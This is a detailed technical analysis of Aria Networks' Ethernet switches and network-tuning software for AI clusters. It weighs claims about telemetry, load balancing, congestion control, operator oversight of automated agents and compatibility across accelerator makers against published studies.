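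The closest independent measurement comes from Amazon. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job in which a GPU's network adapter failed. NCCL automatically redirected the traffic through another GPU's adapter, which then carried twice its normal load. The job continued and no hardware alarm went off, but each step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. This lowered throughput by about 3.4%, which is between the two readings of Aria's figure.

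The ring formula implies that one slow link adds about as much delay in a ring of 100 as in a ring of 10,000. But a larger cluster has slow links more often. If each NIC is faulty for one hour in every 10,000, a cluster with 10,000 NICs will have, on average, one faulty NIC at any given time, while a cluster with 100 will have one about 1% of the time.

The loss also lasts only as long as the fault. On the first reading, if an operator finds and replaces bad NICs quickly enough that one is in use only 5% of the time, it loses less than 0.1% of output over the year. Aria doesn't make NICs, so it can't prevent these faults and could only help the customer find them sooner or work around them.

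### Inference, the KV cache and rare delays

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the accelerator stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each layer. These form the KV cache, which has to cross the network when one group of machines processes the question and another writes the answer.

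The cache can be large. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, so at two bytes per number its cache takes up about half a megabyte per token. A 10,000-token question, roughly the length of a long report, produces a 5.2-gigabyte cache. Sending it takes 52 milliseconds over one 800 Gb/s link, or 103 milliseconds if the link runs at half speed.

When the network is slow during inference, the user waits a little longer for the first word, but the accelerators can generate answers for other users in the meantime. A slow network therefore tends to cause delays before it reduces output. Output falls mainly when the operator has promised fast responses and has to give each accelerator fewer requests to keep that promise.

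In theCUBE's *Mansour Karam, Aria Networks* (2026), Karam stressed a different problem. A request may split into thousands of parts, and the answer has to wait for the slowest. Network engineers call the time taken by the slowest few transfers tail latency. If 1 in 1,000 parts is slow and a request has 1,000 parts, the chance that at least one of them is slow is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 100 parts it is 10%. The formula holds only if slow parts occur independently. If they all come from one bad transceiver, they are concentrated in the requests that use it, so fewer requests are affected.

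The 63% also reflects only how often a delay occurs, and its length matters at least as much. DeepSeek-V3 needs 116 all-to-all exchanges, one after another, for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer needs 58,000. If 1 in 1,000 is slow, almost every answer will include some slow ones, about 58 on average. If each adds 250 microseconds, the total is about 15 milliseconds, which nobody would notice in an answer that takes ten seconds to write. But a single ten-second pause to find a new route would double the waiting time.

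Training steps have even more parts. OpenAI says that one step can involve many millions of transfers, so even a one-in-a-million delay will affect nearly every step. Bonato and colleagues estimated how much Grok-1 training on 4,096 GPUs would slow if some messages took 250 microseconds instead of 5. With 1% of messages delayed, training slowed by no more than 1%, and with 10% delayed, by 5%. These estimates are probably too low, because they are weighted averages of one calculated run in which all messages were fast and another in which all were slow. Such an average can't show a single late message holding up all the other GPUs.

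There is less evidence on inference, and it is mixed. In the same study, neither bandwidth nor latency had much effect on Llama 8B running on eight GPUs. According to the 2026 slides *MRC & MSCCL++*, GPUs spend 10% to 40% of inference time on communication. Both can be true, because an 8-billion-parameter model fits on a single GPU and barely needs a network, while the slides' figure probably includes traffic inside scale-up groups. Neither source separately measures the effect of the scale-out network in a large inference cluster, which is the case that matters most to Aria.

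### Losses that a better network can't recover

In one large job, the *HyperParallel-FSDP* run on Huawei's accelerators, the chips spent 65.1% of the time calculating, 31.4% on exposed communication and 3.5% idle. MFU was 19.1%. If a perfect network had removed all the exposed communication, the job would have taken 68.6% as long, and MFU would have risen to 27.8%.

That would have been a big improvement, but the accelerators would still have fallen more than 70% short of their theoretical peak. Most of the loss occurred while they were calculating, when they ran at only 29% of their peak speed. Inefficient software and waiting for memory are common causes. The 384 cards also match the size of one Huawei scale-up group, so this traffic may not have passed through scale-out switches like Aria's.

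Even the time recorded as communication isn't always caused by the network. An accelerator that finishes its calculation late delays the all-reduce just as a slow NIC does, and the other accelerators record the same wait. Liu and colleagues found that when a GPU heated up from 50°C to 77°C, its clock speed fell by 28%, from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz. Wrong settings for the servers' main processors reduced training throughput by up to 15%. A better network would fix neither problem, although its measurements might help to find them.

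Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, separated the two kinds of delay. They studied 3,079 training jobs run at ByteDance from January to May 2024, each using at least 128 GPUs. They timed each exchange from the moment the last participant was ready, so waiting for a late GPU didn't count as network delay. They then simulated how long each job would have taken if no GPU or transfer had been slower than its peers.

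Stragglers, the parts that lag behind the rest, wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. Slow calculation caused most of this waste, and communication caused very little. Common causes were an uneven division of the model among the GPUs, texts of different lengths, and pauses while the software cleared unused memory.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the network is usually to blame, but ByteDance had deliberately built more network capacity than it needed and tuned it carefully. The method also compares each transfer with the median of similar ones, so it can detect one slow link but not a network that slows all transfers equally.

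Communication may cause more of the delay in clusters with less network capacity. Wu and colleagues' FALCON study, which *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites, covered clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. Slow components affected 59% of the jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by an average of 35%. Lin and colleagues note that FALCON, unlike their own study, found communication to be the main cause. A customer's potential gain from Aria therefore depends heavily on how good its network already is, and an operator like ByteDance would have little to gain.

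## How does Aria's system measure and adjust the network?

Aria's system works as a control loop. Code in the switches measures the traffic, and software combines the measurements with data from the servers. The software then either changes a setting or alerts a person, and measures again to check the effect. The switches supply much of the data and carry out many of the changes.

### The switches and their operating system

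Network World lists three models. It doesn't say how Aria cools the first.

| Model | Broadcom chip | Ports | Total capacity | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aria Switch 800G | Tomahawk 5 | 64 at 800G | 51.2 Tb/s | Not given |
| Aria Switch 1.6T High Radix | Tomahawk 6 | 128 at 800G | 102.4 Tb/s | Air |
| Aria Switch 1.6T | Tomahawk 6 | 64 at 1.6T | 102.4 Tb/s | Air or liquid |

The second name is confusing, because that model's ports run at 800G. "High radix" means that a switch has many ports.

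Aria planned to build the 128-port model with 1,024 lanes of 100 gigabits per second, according to Converge Digest. Much of today's 800G equipment uses eight such lanes per port. A switch chip with 200-gigabit lanes often needs an extra chip, called a gearbox, to convert between the two speeds when it connects to this equipment. Using 100-gigabit lanes throughout avoids the need for a gearbox.

The basic hardware is not unusual. Supermicro's *SSE-T8164S* also has 64 ports at 800G and a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second, and it comes with a version of SONiC that Broadcom maintains for business customers.

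SONiC, which began at Microsoft, is free, and many companies contribute to it. Their contributions bring new features quickly, but an operator also needs a version that is known to work on its switches. A supplier that sells a "hardened" SONiC has usually picked one version, tested it on its own hardware, fixed the faults it found and promised support. "Hardened" has no standard definition, and Aria has not published a list of its changes. Supermicro's customers also get a supported SONiC, so it is Aria's telemetry and control software that could set its switches apart.

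SONiC runs its functions in separate containers, so an administrator can update one without stopping the others. This suits Aria's plan to send customers new software every week. Network World reports that established suppliers typically do so once or twice a year. Weekly updates bring fixes sooner, but each one could also break a working network. An operator halfway through a two-month training run would probably want to postpone most of them.

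### How fine is the telemetry?

The loop starts inside the switch chip, which contains small general-purpose ARM processors as well as the circuits that forward packets. Karam says Aria's code runs on these processors. The code reads counters that the chip keeps about its traffic, queues and errors.

These counters are built into Broadcom's chips. Karam told Network World in November 2025 that the chips already have "tons of telemetry at the microsecond resolution", and that the difficulty was extracting, storing and processing the data and then acting on it. Any other company that buys the chips can try to do the same.

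Aria Networks claims a resolution "100–10,000x finer" than "traditional tools". CRN gives the range as 10 to 10,000 times. The claim's meaning depends on which tools Aria has in mind. Karam told theCUBE that typical equipment collects data every second or every 30 seconds. Kentik, which sells network monitoring, says an older method, SNMP polling, collects data every one to five minutes.

| Interval of the older tool | 100 times finer | 10,000 times finer |
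|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 milliseconds | 100 microseconds |
| 30 seconds | 300 milliseconds | 3 milliseconds |
| 1 minute | 600 milliseconds | 6 milliseconds |
| 5 minutes | 3 seconds | 30 milliseconds |

The shortest sampling interval that fits the published range and Karam's own baseline is 100 microseconds. Yet Karam told theCUBE that telemetry has to be "at the microsecond resolution", and sampling every microsecond would be a million times finer than sampling every second. Aria may be understating its product, but "microsecond" more likely refers to something other than the sampling interval, such as the precision of each event's timestamp.

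That would still be very useful. A microburst, a sudden surge of traffic that fills a queue, typically lasts tens or hundreds of microseconds, according to *BurstRadar* (2018). If an idle port ran at full speed for 30 microseconds, a reading every 100 microseconds would show a load of 30% in one interval, which is at least visible. A reading every 3 milliseconds would show 1%, and a reading every second would show 0.003%.

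Aria Networks' web page *Aria Switch 800G* advertises "100 to 10,000x the resolution of competitors". But competitors also have tools that go beyond periodic readings. In Arista's *End to end troubleshooting in Data Centers* (2024), a slide about microbursts labels 30-second polling and one-second streaming "Bad", then presents an analyzer that monitors queue lengths in the switch hardware. Aria's multiple may therefore be correct for a rival's routine monitoring but not for its best tool.

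### Too much data to send away

Each reading of an 8-byte counter on 128 ports produces about a kilobyte. At one reading every 100 microseconds, or 10,000 per second, the volume is

8 bytes × 128 ports × 10,000 per second ≈ 10 MB per second

for each switch. That is manageable, but one counter per port doesn't explain much. With 50 counters per port, a switch would produce about 512 megabytes per second. A full two-tier network of 192 such switches would produce 98 gigabytes per second, or about 8.5 petabytes a day. If Aria really did read the counters every microsecond, all these figures would be 100 times higher.

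The obvious solution is to process the data inside the switch, where they arise. *Making Decisions at Data Plane Speeds* (Narayana, 2023) recommends filtering and summarizing them there, based on work on microbursts in which new switch chips produced "a firehose of per-packet data". For example, the code could record only the longest queue in each interval and save the details when that queue passes a limit.

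Karam told CRN that earlier monitoring products failed because they dumped telemetry into a large store and left customers to interpret it. Aria's software is supposed to pick out what matters and act on it. But any such filter discards data before anyone knows whether it is important. If a new kind of fault doesn't trigger the filter, an engineer who investigates the fault the next day won't have the fine-grained record.

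### Matching the network with the job

Aria's software places data from the switches, transceivers, NICs, servers, accelerators and jobs on the same timeline to tell whether a full queue is the cause of a slow job, a result of it, or unrelated, according to Karam's interview with Pulse 2.0. Aria aims to judge the whole route of a transfer instead of each switch separately. "It's really about the end-to-end path", Karam told Network World in 2025.

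Karam gives an example from Aria's launch event, where someone asked the system, "Why is my training job slow?" The system combined data from the network, the GPUs and the software that manages training, and found a 200-microsecond congestion event. It then guided the operator toward a solution.

Two readings 100 microseconds apart could catch such an event, and one-second monitoring would miss it. But a single delay of 200 microseconds can't make a job noticeably slow, because it is only 0.01% of a two-second training step. The delay would have to recur often to do that. One pass through DeepSeek-V3 involves 116 all-to-all exchanges, so a 200-microsecond delay in each would add 23 milliseconds, or about 1% of a two-second step. In his account, Karam doesn't say how often the event happened.

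Such matching also requires accurate clocks. Server clocks set by the usual internet method can differ by a millisecond, five times the length of the event in the demonstration. The software could then record a queue as forming before the transfer that caused it. A more precise method using hardware in NICs and switches keeps the difference below a microsecond, but every device on the path has to support it.

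### Adjusting the load balancing

Aria's software can change how switches spread traffic over parallel links. With dynamic load balancing, a switch takes the current load into account instead of assigning each transfer to a path at random.

One way to spread traffic is to choose a link separately for every packet. This spreads the load most evenly, but packets that take different paths can arrive out of order. The receiving NIC then has to reorder them, and a NIC that can't may request retransmission even though no packets were lost.

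Keysight's *Flowlet Load Balancing for AI Workloads* (2026) presents flowlets as a middle ground. A flowlet is a burst of packets with a pause before and after it. The switch sends each burst over one link and may choose another link for the next. If the pause is long enough, the earlier packets have already arrived, so the later ones can't overtake them.

The switch therefore needs a setting, the inactivity interval, for how long a transfer must pause before the switch may move it to another link. Suppose a transfer's current link has a queue of one megabyte and another link is empty. At 800 gigabits per second, the queue takes 10 microseconds to clear. With an interval of 5 microseconds, the switch could move the next burst too early and put packets out of order. With an interval of 500 microseconds, the packets would stay in order, but the transfer might never pause long enough to change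 links. The best interval depends on the length of the queues and the timing of the job's bursts, both of which change, which is a reason to adjust it continuously.

Neither the mechanism nor the automatic adjustment is unique to Aria. The switch supplier cloudswit.ch describes a flowlet method for SONiC that uses the switch chip's functions. Techstrong TV's *Day 2* covers a Juniper demonstration in which software adjusted the inactivity interval automatically.

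NICs can also balance the load. *Predictive Load Balancing for RDMA Traffic* (Nosrati and Ghaderi, 2025) describes Hopper, a method in which the sending server monitors its current path and moves traffic to a less congested one, without any change to the switches. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025) compared methods that run in servers with those that run in switches and found that they performed about equally well, except when the network was slow to find new routes after a change. A customer whose NICs already balance the load well would gain less from Aria's adjustments.

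### Adjusting the congestion control

During incast, when many accelerators send to the same one, the senders have to slow down. In most RoCE networks, they do so by a method called DCQCN, short for Data Center Quantized Congestion Notification, which has four steps:

1. A switch marks some of the packets that pass through a growing queue.
2. The receiving NIC sees the marks and sends a notification to the sender.
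3. The sending NIC reduces its speed by a percentage. If congestion has been persistent, it cuts the speed by up to half.
4. When notifications stop, the sender speeds up again. At first it repeatedly closes half the gap to its previous speed, and then it continues in small fixed steps.

A sender at 400 gigabits per second that cuts its speed by half drops to 200, then recovers to 300, 350 and 375. If it receives a second notification while it is at 200, it drops to 100 and its target becomes 200, its speed before that cut. It quickly returns to almost 200, but raising the target back to 400 in steps of 50 megabits per second, a common choice, would take 4,000 steps. DCQCN therefore allows larger steps when a path stays clear for a while.

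*A Congestion-Aware RDMA Front-End for LST Advanced Camera Readout* (2026), a paper about a telescope camera project, shows the effect of DCQCN on three senders sharing one 10-gigabit receiver. Each sender alternated between full-speed bursts and near silence without DCQCN, but settled at about 3.3 gigabits per second with it. When one sender finished, the other two rose to about 4.9 each, and the last reached 9.7 once it was alone.

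Tuning means choosing the numbers in these steps, three of which are set on the switch: the queue length at which it starts to mark packets, the length at which marking reaches its planned maximum, and the share of packets it marks at that point. Beyond the second length, it marks every packet. If marking starts too early, senders slow down while the link still has room. If it starts too late, the buffer fills and RoCE's safety mechanism stops traffic on neighboring switches.

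Experts disagree widely about good values. On *SAKURAONE* (2026), a Japanese cluster for language models, switches start marking packets when the queue reaches 2 megabytes and mark 1% of them at 10 megabytes. The expert settings that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *PARALEON* start marking at 1.6 megabytes and reach 20% at 6.4 megabytes. With a queue of 6 megabytes, the *SAKURAONE* settings would mark 0.5% of packets and the *PARALEON* settings about 18%.

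DCQCN has more than ten settings, most of them in the NICs. These control how often the receiver may send notifications, how sharply the sender slows down and how fast it recovers. Aria doesn't sell NICs, so customers would have to let Aria's software change these settings on their servers. Network World reports that Aria tunes DCQCN but doesn't specify whether this includes the NIC settings.

Some problems can only be solved in the NICs. In Azure's data centers, Microsoft found that newer NICs overloaded the receiving side of older ones, while older NICs slowed down too much when sending to newer ones, because the newer NICs returned notifications too often. Microsoft changed how the newer NICs limit and combine their notifications; changing a switch threshold would not have corrected the mismatch.

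### Does automatic tuning work?

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the settings matter. On a cluster of 128 H100 GPUs, they ran an all-to-all exchange with Nvidia's default settings and then with the experts' settings. For data sizes from 512 megabytes to 8 gigabytes, the exchange ran 2.7 to 5.7 times as fast with the experts' settings. They report that a complete manual tuning usually takes about a week and has to be repeated when the traffic changes.

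Their system, PARALEON, automates this. It measures throughput, delay and pauses, changes several settings at once, and keeps the new ones if the result is better. It occasionally accepts a worse result so that it doesn't get stuck with settings that small changes alone can't improve. On a test network of 32 servers with H100 GPUs, PARALEON achieved up to 19.5% more bandwidth than the default and expert settings. Several members of the team work at Infrawaves, which has since added PARALEON to its tools.

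The default settings were several times slower on the first network, but they must have performed much better on the second, or PARALEON would have beaten them by far more than 19.5%. This may be because exchanges on the second network had at most 32 participants instead of 128, so fewer senders competed for each receiver. The largest gain came from one careful manual tuning, and continuous automatic tuning added a much smaller one.

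Even a 19.5% bandwidth gain speeds up training only modestly. If accelerators spend 10% of each step waiting for data, the wait shrinks to 8.4% of the original step time, and throughput rises by about 1.7%. The benefit is larger for models whose accelerators spend more of each step waiting.

PARALEON also needed much less detailed telemetry than Aria promises. It took measurements every 30 milliseconds on the test network and every millisecond in simulations. Shorter intervals helped in the simulations, but Chen and colleagues suggest that readings every few seconds could be enough for language-model training because its traffic is so regular. They didn't test this on real training jobs.

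This kind of search takes time. With the settings from its simulation, PARALEON needs 280 trials, which take 0.28 seconds at one millisecond each and 8.4 seconds at 30 milliseconds. Traffic has to stay similar during the search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't keep up with changes that last microseconds. A tuner can prepare the network for the next microburst of a familiar type, but the switches and NICs have to handle the burst itself. Microsecond telemetry is therefore more useful for finding faults than for tuning.

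*Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution. The tests used ordinary data center traffic in three classes, each with its own limit for the slowest 1% of transfers. On a small network with nine settings, a standard optimization method took about 30 minutes to settle. Until then it tried many poor combinations, and the traffic repeatedly exceeded its limits. A second tuner, which learned by trial and error from rewards, made little progress in an hour.

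The team's own system, Polyphony, first uses a model to predict what a change would do. These predictions were off by 18% on average, and when the team applied the settings that looked best in the model, all three classes missed their limits. Polyphony therefore corrects the model with live measurements and makes only small changes around the best settings found so far. It met the limits within 10 minutes and recovered from large shifts in traffic within 15.

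Part of the difference from PARALEON is what the systems measure. Average throughput is fairly stable from moment to moment, but the speed of the slowest 1% of transfers varies a lot by chance, so a tuner that measures it needs more time to tell whether a change helped. Training depends on the slowest transfers, so Zhao and colleagues' problem is closer to Aria's in this respect, although they didn't use AI traffic or DCQCN.

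Operators of AI clusters have managed without continuous tuning. SAKURAONE's engineers chose their settings in tests before opening the cluster and left them unchanged throughout the period they studied, January to March 2025, though they plan to adjust them as workloads change. According to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), DeepSeek switched DCQCN off because it found no settings that suited both training and storage traffic, and arranged its network to avoid congestion in other ways. DeepSeek's experience supports Aria's criticism of fixed settings, but it also shows that a skilled operator has alternatives to constant adjustment.

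One alternative is to tune the servers' software. *Network Contention State Aware Dynamic Optimizer for Accelerator Collective Communication Libraries* (2026) describes a program that detects congestion and changes how accelerators exchange data. In tests on a supercomputer network shared with other jobs, it made six AI workloads up to 65% faster when the network was congested. A cluster running only one job would probably gain less.

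Automatic tuning was also an established product idea before Aria. *Automated Congestion Management in the AI Data Center with Juniper Networks*, by Subrahmanian and Singh, presents a DCQCN auto-tuning application for Apstra, the product Karam sold to Juniper. Aria's version would have to be better than these earlier ones, and Aria has not published a comparison.

### Agents at different speeds

Aria calls the programs that make these changes "agents" and arranges them in layers. Agents in the lower layers act quickly on a few measurements, while those in the higher layers take longer and consider more of the cluster.

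| Time | Task |
|---|---|
| Microseconds | Code in the switch chip reacts to a link event, such as a transceiver that flaps |
| Milliseconds | The lower layers move traffic between leaves and spines to other links |
| Seconds to many minutes ahead | Software predicts that a transceiver will fail, so that someone can replace it |
| Not given | Higher layers decide which paths large transfers take across the cluster |
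| As long as a conversation takes | A language model in the cloud answers operators' questions |

The times come from Network World and Karam's interview with theCUBE. Rerouting in milliseconds would be much faster than a conventional network, but slower than OpenAI's MRC. Rerouting also doesn't help an accelerator whose only link has failed.

The lowest of these layers isn't AI. Karam called it "deterministic", meaning that the same event always causes the same reaction, and compared it to pulling a finger away from a flame. This makes sense because a program with microseconds to respond has no time for complicated reasoning.

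Predicting failures could be especially useful because a crash can force thousands of accelerators to repeat work. Karam says that transceivers fail in a specific pattern. But a full two-tier network of 128-port switches has up to 32,768 transceivers, so if the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each month, technicians would replace about 33 good ones. Aria has not published the share of failures it predicts or its rate of false alarms.

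The language model replaces a conventional dashboard. Operators see alerts, ask about them in ordinary language, and get relevant charts. Other programs can also query the network through an interface that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. A job scheduler could use this interface to avoid a rack with a failing link, and software that distributes users' requests could use it to avoid a congested part of the cluster.

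### Who is in control?

In its April release, Aria promises that the system fine-tunes the network "without manual intervention" and acts before anyone files a ticket. Later in 2026, Karam told theCUBE that he was "not a big fan" of self-driving networks. He said operators wouldn't want their network to "self-drive off a cliff" and compared Aria's software to an airplane's autopilot, which still needs a pilot.

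The two statements are compatible if the software makes small, routine adjustments and people make the bigger decisions. SiliconANGLE describes a similar division, in which agents handle load balancing and congestion by themselves and alert a person when they find a potential technical problem. Karam's phrase in Pulse 2.0, "guided or automated resolution", allows for both.

But Aria has not published where the boundary lies. A customer would need to know which changes require approval, how far the software can move a setting, and how it reverses a change that makes things worse. These limits matter because software can spread a mistake. A faulty NIC delays the jobs that use it, but a bad marking threshold copied to all 192 switches could slow every job in the cluster.

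Karam is most cautious about general-purpose language models. He told Network World that if a supplier simply adds one to an existing network and lets it act, "it could hallucinate and bring down the network". A model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false answer. He argues that such a model lacks the data and context it needs, and told Pulse 2.0 that it also lacks the necessary controls.

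The point about controls is stronger because a firm limit on what the model can change works even when its decision is wrong, whereas better data make a wrong decision less likely. Polyphony's rule of making only small changes around settings that have worked is one such limit.

*CCA Reimagined* (2026), which used a language model to control congestion on ordinary internet connections, supports Karam's caution. The model could adapt to varied conditions, but the study lists the amount of computing it needs and the stability of its decisions as unsolved problems. Aria avoids much of this difficulty if its language model only explains and recommends while simpler programs operate the network. Karam's description suggests this design, though he also says the higher layers use language models to reason about the data center as a whole.

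### Engineers in the customer's team

Aria also places its own engineers with customers, from network design through installation and tuning. Karam told Network World that everything these engineers do "ultimately gets engineered back into the products", and that the work isn't a separate consulting business. If they solve the same problem for two customers, for example, the next weekly update can include an automatic solution. CRN reports that Aria's sales partners may eventually provide these engineers themselves.

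The arrangement makes sense for a young product, because clusters differ in their NICs, cabling and workloads, and the 128-GPU test shows how much an expert can gain by replacing default settings. The arrangement also limits how fast Aria can grow, at least until the software or its partners can take over most of the work.

The engineers make it harder for a customer to judge the software. If a cluster speeds up after Aria arrives, the cause may be one-time manual tuning that any good network engineer could have done on another company's switches. To isolate the software's effect, the customer could let the engineers finish their work, then run the same job with the automatic adjustments on and off.

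## Can one network work with every AI chip?

Ethernet works the same way with any accelerator at the cable and mostly the same way at the NIC, but it does not hide the differences between accelerators inside an Nvidia rack or a group of Google TPUs. Aria's compatibility claim covers all of these. Babu reported that customers could change chips without overhauling the network. Converge Digest reported in February 2026 that Aria's designs support Nvidia GPUs, AMD accelerators, Google TPUs and custom chips "within a common fabric", in both scale-up and scale-out networks.

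### The cable and the port

A switch never interacts with an accelerator directly. It forwards packets by their addresses, and those don't depend on which company made the chip that produced the data. Only the speed, plug and signal type have to match.

Juniper Networks' *AMD Configuration* describes servers with eight AMD MI300X GPUs and either Broadcom or AMD NICs. Both NICs run at 400G, but Juniper lists transceivers with different plugs for them. Both transceivers use the same optical type, DR4, which sends four 100-gigabit-per-second streams over separate fibers, so the operator can use either NIC without changing anything at the switch. One 800G port can serve two such NICs if its transceiver splits the port in half.

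### The NIC and the protocol

RoCE is a common protocol for NICs from different makers. AMD's *Hardware support matrix* lists AMD's Pollara 400, several Broadcom models and Nvidia's ConnectX-7 for use with AMD GPUs. An AMD GPU can therefore send data through an Nvidia NIC and a switch from any maker.

RoCE alone doesn't prevent collisions, however. Spreading each transfer's packets over many paths does, if some device can handle packets that arrive out of order. In Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet system, the switch and the NIC share this work:

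1. The sending NIC marks the packets that switches may route freely.
2. Each switch sends each marked packet through whichever suitable port is least busy.
3. The receiving NIC writes each packet to its proper place in memory, whatever order the packets arrive in.

The monitoring data that Nvidia describes reflects this division. The NIC counts packets marked for adaptive routing, and the switch records the routes it chose.

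An operator who puts Aria switches between Nvidia NICs keeps RoCE but loses Nvidia's method of choosing a port for each packet. Broadcom's switch chips can also choose a port for each packet, so Aria could supply a substitute. The operator would need to know that the NICs accept packets that arrive out of order without requesting retransmission, and Aria has not published a test of this combination.

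In the 64-GPU test described earlier, ordinary RoCE reached about half of the possible throughput in a ring all-reduce. If accelerators spend 10% of each training step waiting for data on a well-balanced network, halving the throughput doubles the wait, which makes each step 10% longer and cuts output by about 9%. That is close to a worst case, because flowlets or careful tuning would recover part of the loss.

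MRC, the protocol that OpenAI and Microsoft use, does nearly all of this work in the NICs. Each packet carries its final memory address, so the receiver can store it immediately, and the sender rotates through a set of path labels, typically 128 to 256. Araujo and colleagues implemented MRC in NICs from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. They also ran it over Nvidia's Spectrum switches and over Arista switches with Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, the chip in Aria's 800G model.

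This is the best evidence that a buyer doesn't need to buy switches and NICs from the same company. But the production clusters OpenAI names all use Nvidia's GB200, so they don't show that NICs from different makers work well together in one job. MRC supports only RDMA write operations, so software that needs other RDMA operations has to use ordinary RoCE.

With MRC, OpenAI and Microsoft also switched off dynamic routing, the process by which switches find new routes after a failure. MRC avoids a broken path before the switches react, and if they then change their routes, they upset the way MRC has balanced the traffic. An operator who follows this design would have little use for Aria's automatic routing and load balancing, though Aria's telemetry could still help find the broken part.

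### Matched systems and open standards

Nvidia's main argument for a matched system is that one company designs, tests and monitors all of it. In its example, the bandwidth of a long-running language-model job kept dropping. Counters in the NICs showed that they were retransmitting packets, and counters in the switches showed that the errors came from one port on a spine switch. Engineers disabled the port and the bandwidth recovered. They needed both sets of counters to find the fault, and Nvidia's software already displayed them on one screen.

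Aria promises the same service across equipment from several companies, which is harder because each NIC maker defines its own counters. A customer with a single supplier also avoids disputes over whose product caused a fault.

The case for open standards is that a buyer can replace one part at a time, bargain by comparing prices, and turn to another maker if one runs short. OpenAI published MRC partly because it expects shared standards to help it expand with a wider range of partners. A Broadcom executive says in Aria's release that "proprietary fabrics are a thing of the past", but Broadcom has a commercial interest in that view because it sells chips to the companies that build the alternatives.

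Nvidia's system is also less closed than that remark implies. Nvidia helped develop MRC and, according to its announcement of MRC support, lets customers choose between MRC and its own protocol on the same hardware. Dell's *Open Ethernet for AI* describes Spectrum-X switches that run Dell's version of SONiC, the operating system Aria uses. Customers can therefore get an open operating system and an open protocol on Nvidia hardware too.

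In 2025, SemiAnalysis judged that standard Ethernet was still far behind in performance unless a company put significant effort into its own version. MRC has since narrowed that gap, but developing it took OpenAI and five partners two years. Smaller operators depend on NIC and switch makers for this work, which is a reason to value either Nvidia's matched system or a supplier like Aria.

### Where Ultra Ethernet stands

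The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that began in 2023, wants to make such improvements standard. Its specification defines new congestion control and a new RDMA transport that spreads packets over many paths. Version 1.0 appeared in June 2025. The consortium says it had released three minor versions by July 2026, two of which corrected congestion-control algorithms.

Version 1.1 came out on 12 October 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks*, lists several additions:

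- a profile for the short links between accelerators
- packet tags that carry congestion measurements back to the sender
- a way for switches to do part of an all-reduce themselves, by adding up gradients on the way

The last of these needs switches that can do the arithmetic, so a buyer can't assume that a switch already on sale will support it.

A published specification also doesn't guarantee that products work together. The consortium had yet to launch its compliance and interoperability programs when it announced version 1.0 in *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale*. *AI Fabric Bench* (2026) proposes tests that would let buyers compare networks from different makers under both RoCE and Ultra Ethernet. As of July 2026, it was still a draft circulated through the internet standards body IETF.

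Some products already support the new transport. StorageReview reports that AMD's Pollara 400 NIC supports both RoCE and Ultra Ethernet, spreads packets over several paths and accepts packets that arrive out of order. Pollara customers depend much less on the switch than Spectrum-X customers do, so the Pollara is one of the easier NICs for Aria to work with.

### The software that coordinates accelerators

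AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's NCCL, RCCL, offers largely the same functions under the same names. For TPUs, Google's compiler plans the data exchanges in advance. A switch can carry traffic from all three kinds of chip without any changes.

But a job normally uses one of these systems throughout, so an Nvidia GPU and an AMD GPU on the same network can't simply join the same all-reduce. Researchers have built software to bridge the two, but using it is far from routine. In practice, a "common fabric" lets an operator run an Nvidia cluster and an AMD cluster over the same switches, but doesn't merge them into one large cluster.

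Even with a bridge, mixing chips in one job can waste time in a way no switch can fix. Suppose half the accelerators finish their calculation in 2 seconds and the other half in 2.5. The faster half then sits idle for 0.5 seconds of every step, a fifth of the time, unless engineers give it more of the training text.

### NVLink and the links between TPUs

Inside a rack, Nvidia's GPUs communicate over NVLink, which lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly. NVLink is not Ethernet and runs through Nvidia's own switch chips, so an Aria switch can't replace them. Since 2025 Nvidia has let some other companies attach their own chips to NVLink, but this doesn't open Nvidia's racks to other companies' switches. In a GB300 NVL72, Aria's network therefore carries only the data going into or out of the group of 72 GPUs.

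Google's TPUs are further from Aria's model. Each chip in a large TPU system connects directly to six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid with opposite edges connected. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between, so there is no packet switch to replace. Google builds these systems from cubes of 64 chips (4 × 4 × 4) and connects the cubes through optical circuit switches, which steer light with mirrors and don't read packets.

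Google's Ironwood TPU, introduced in 2025, works in groups of up to 9,216 chips. That is more than the 8,192 accelerators that a two-tier network of Aria's 128-port switches can connect at 800G. A very large training job can run inside one group without a scale-out network.

Traffic between groups of TPUs leaves through NICs in the servers that host them. Aria's switches could carry that traffic, as well as traffic to storage and users, so an Aria network can work with TPUs in this limited sense. But Google has mostly kept TPUs in its own data centers, on its own network, which leaves few other companies with any to connect.

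### Ethernet inside the rack

Other chip makers are moving their scale-up links to Ethernet, which could eventually give Aria a way into the rack. The main specification is Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN). Converge Digest's *OCP Releases ESUN 1.0 Spec for Ethernet-Based Scale-Up AI Fabrics* describes the first version, released in early 2026, four months after the project began.

ESUN replaces the usual 20- to 40-byte internet header with a 4-byte one. This matters because accelerators in a rack exchange many small messages. In a message with 128 bytes of data, a 40-byte header takes up about 24% of the header and data combined, while a 4-byte header takes up about 3%. ESUN also adds ways to prevent packet loss and to resend damaged data over a single link.

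Both the switch and the accelerator have to support the new header. Buying an ESUN switch doesn't make an existing NVLink GPU compatible, so the chip maker still decides which networks its chips can use. Nvidia is one of ESUN's 12 founding members but continues to use NVLink in its racks. Google is not a founding member.

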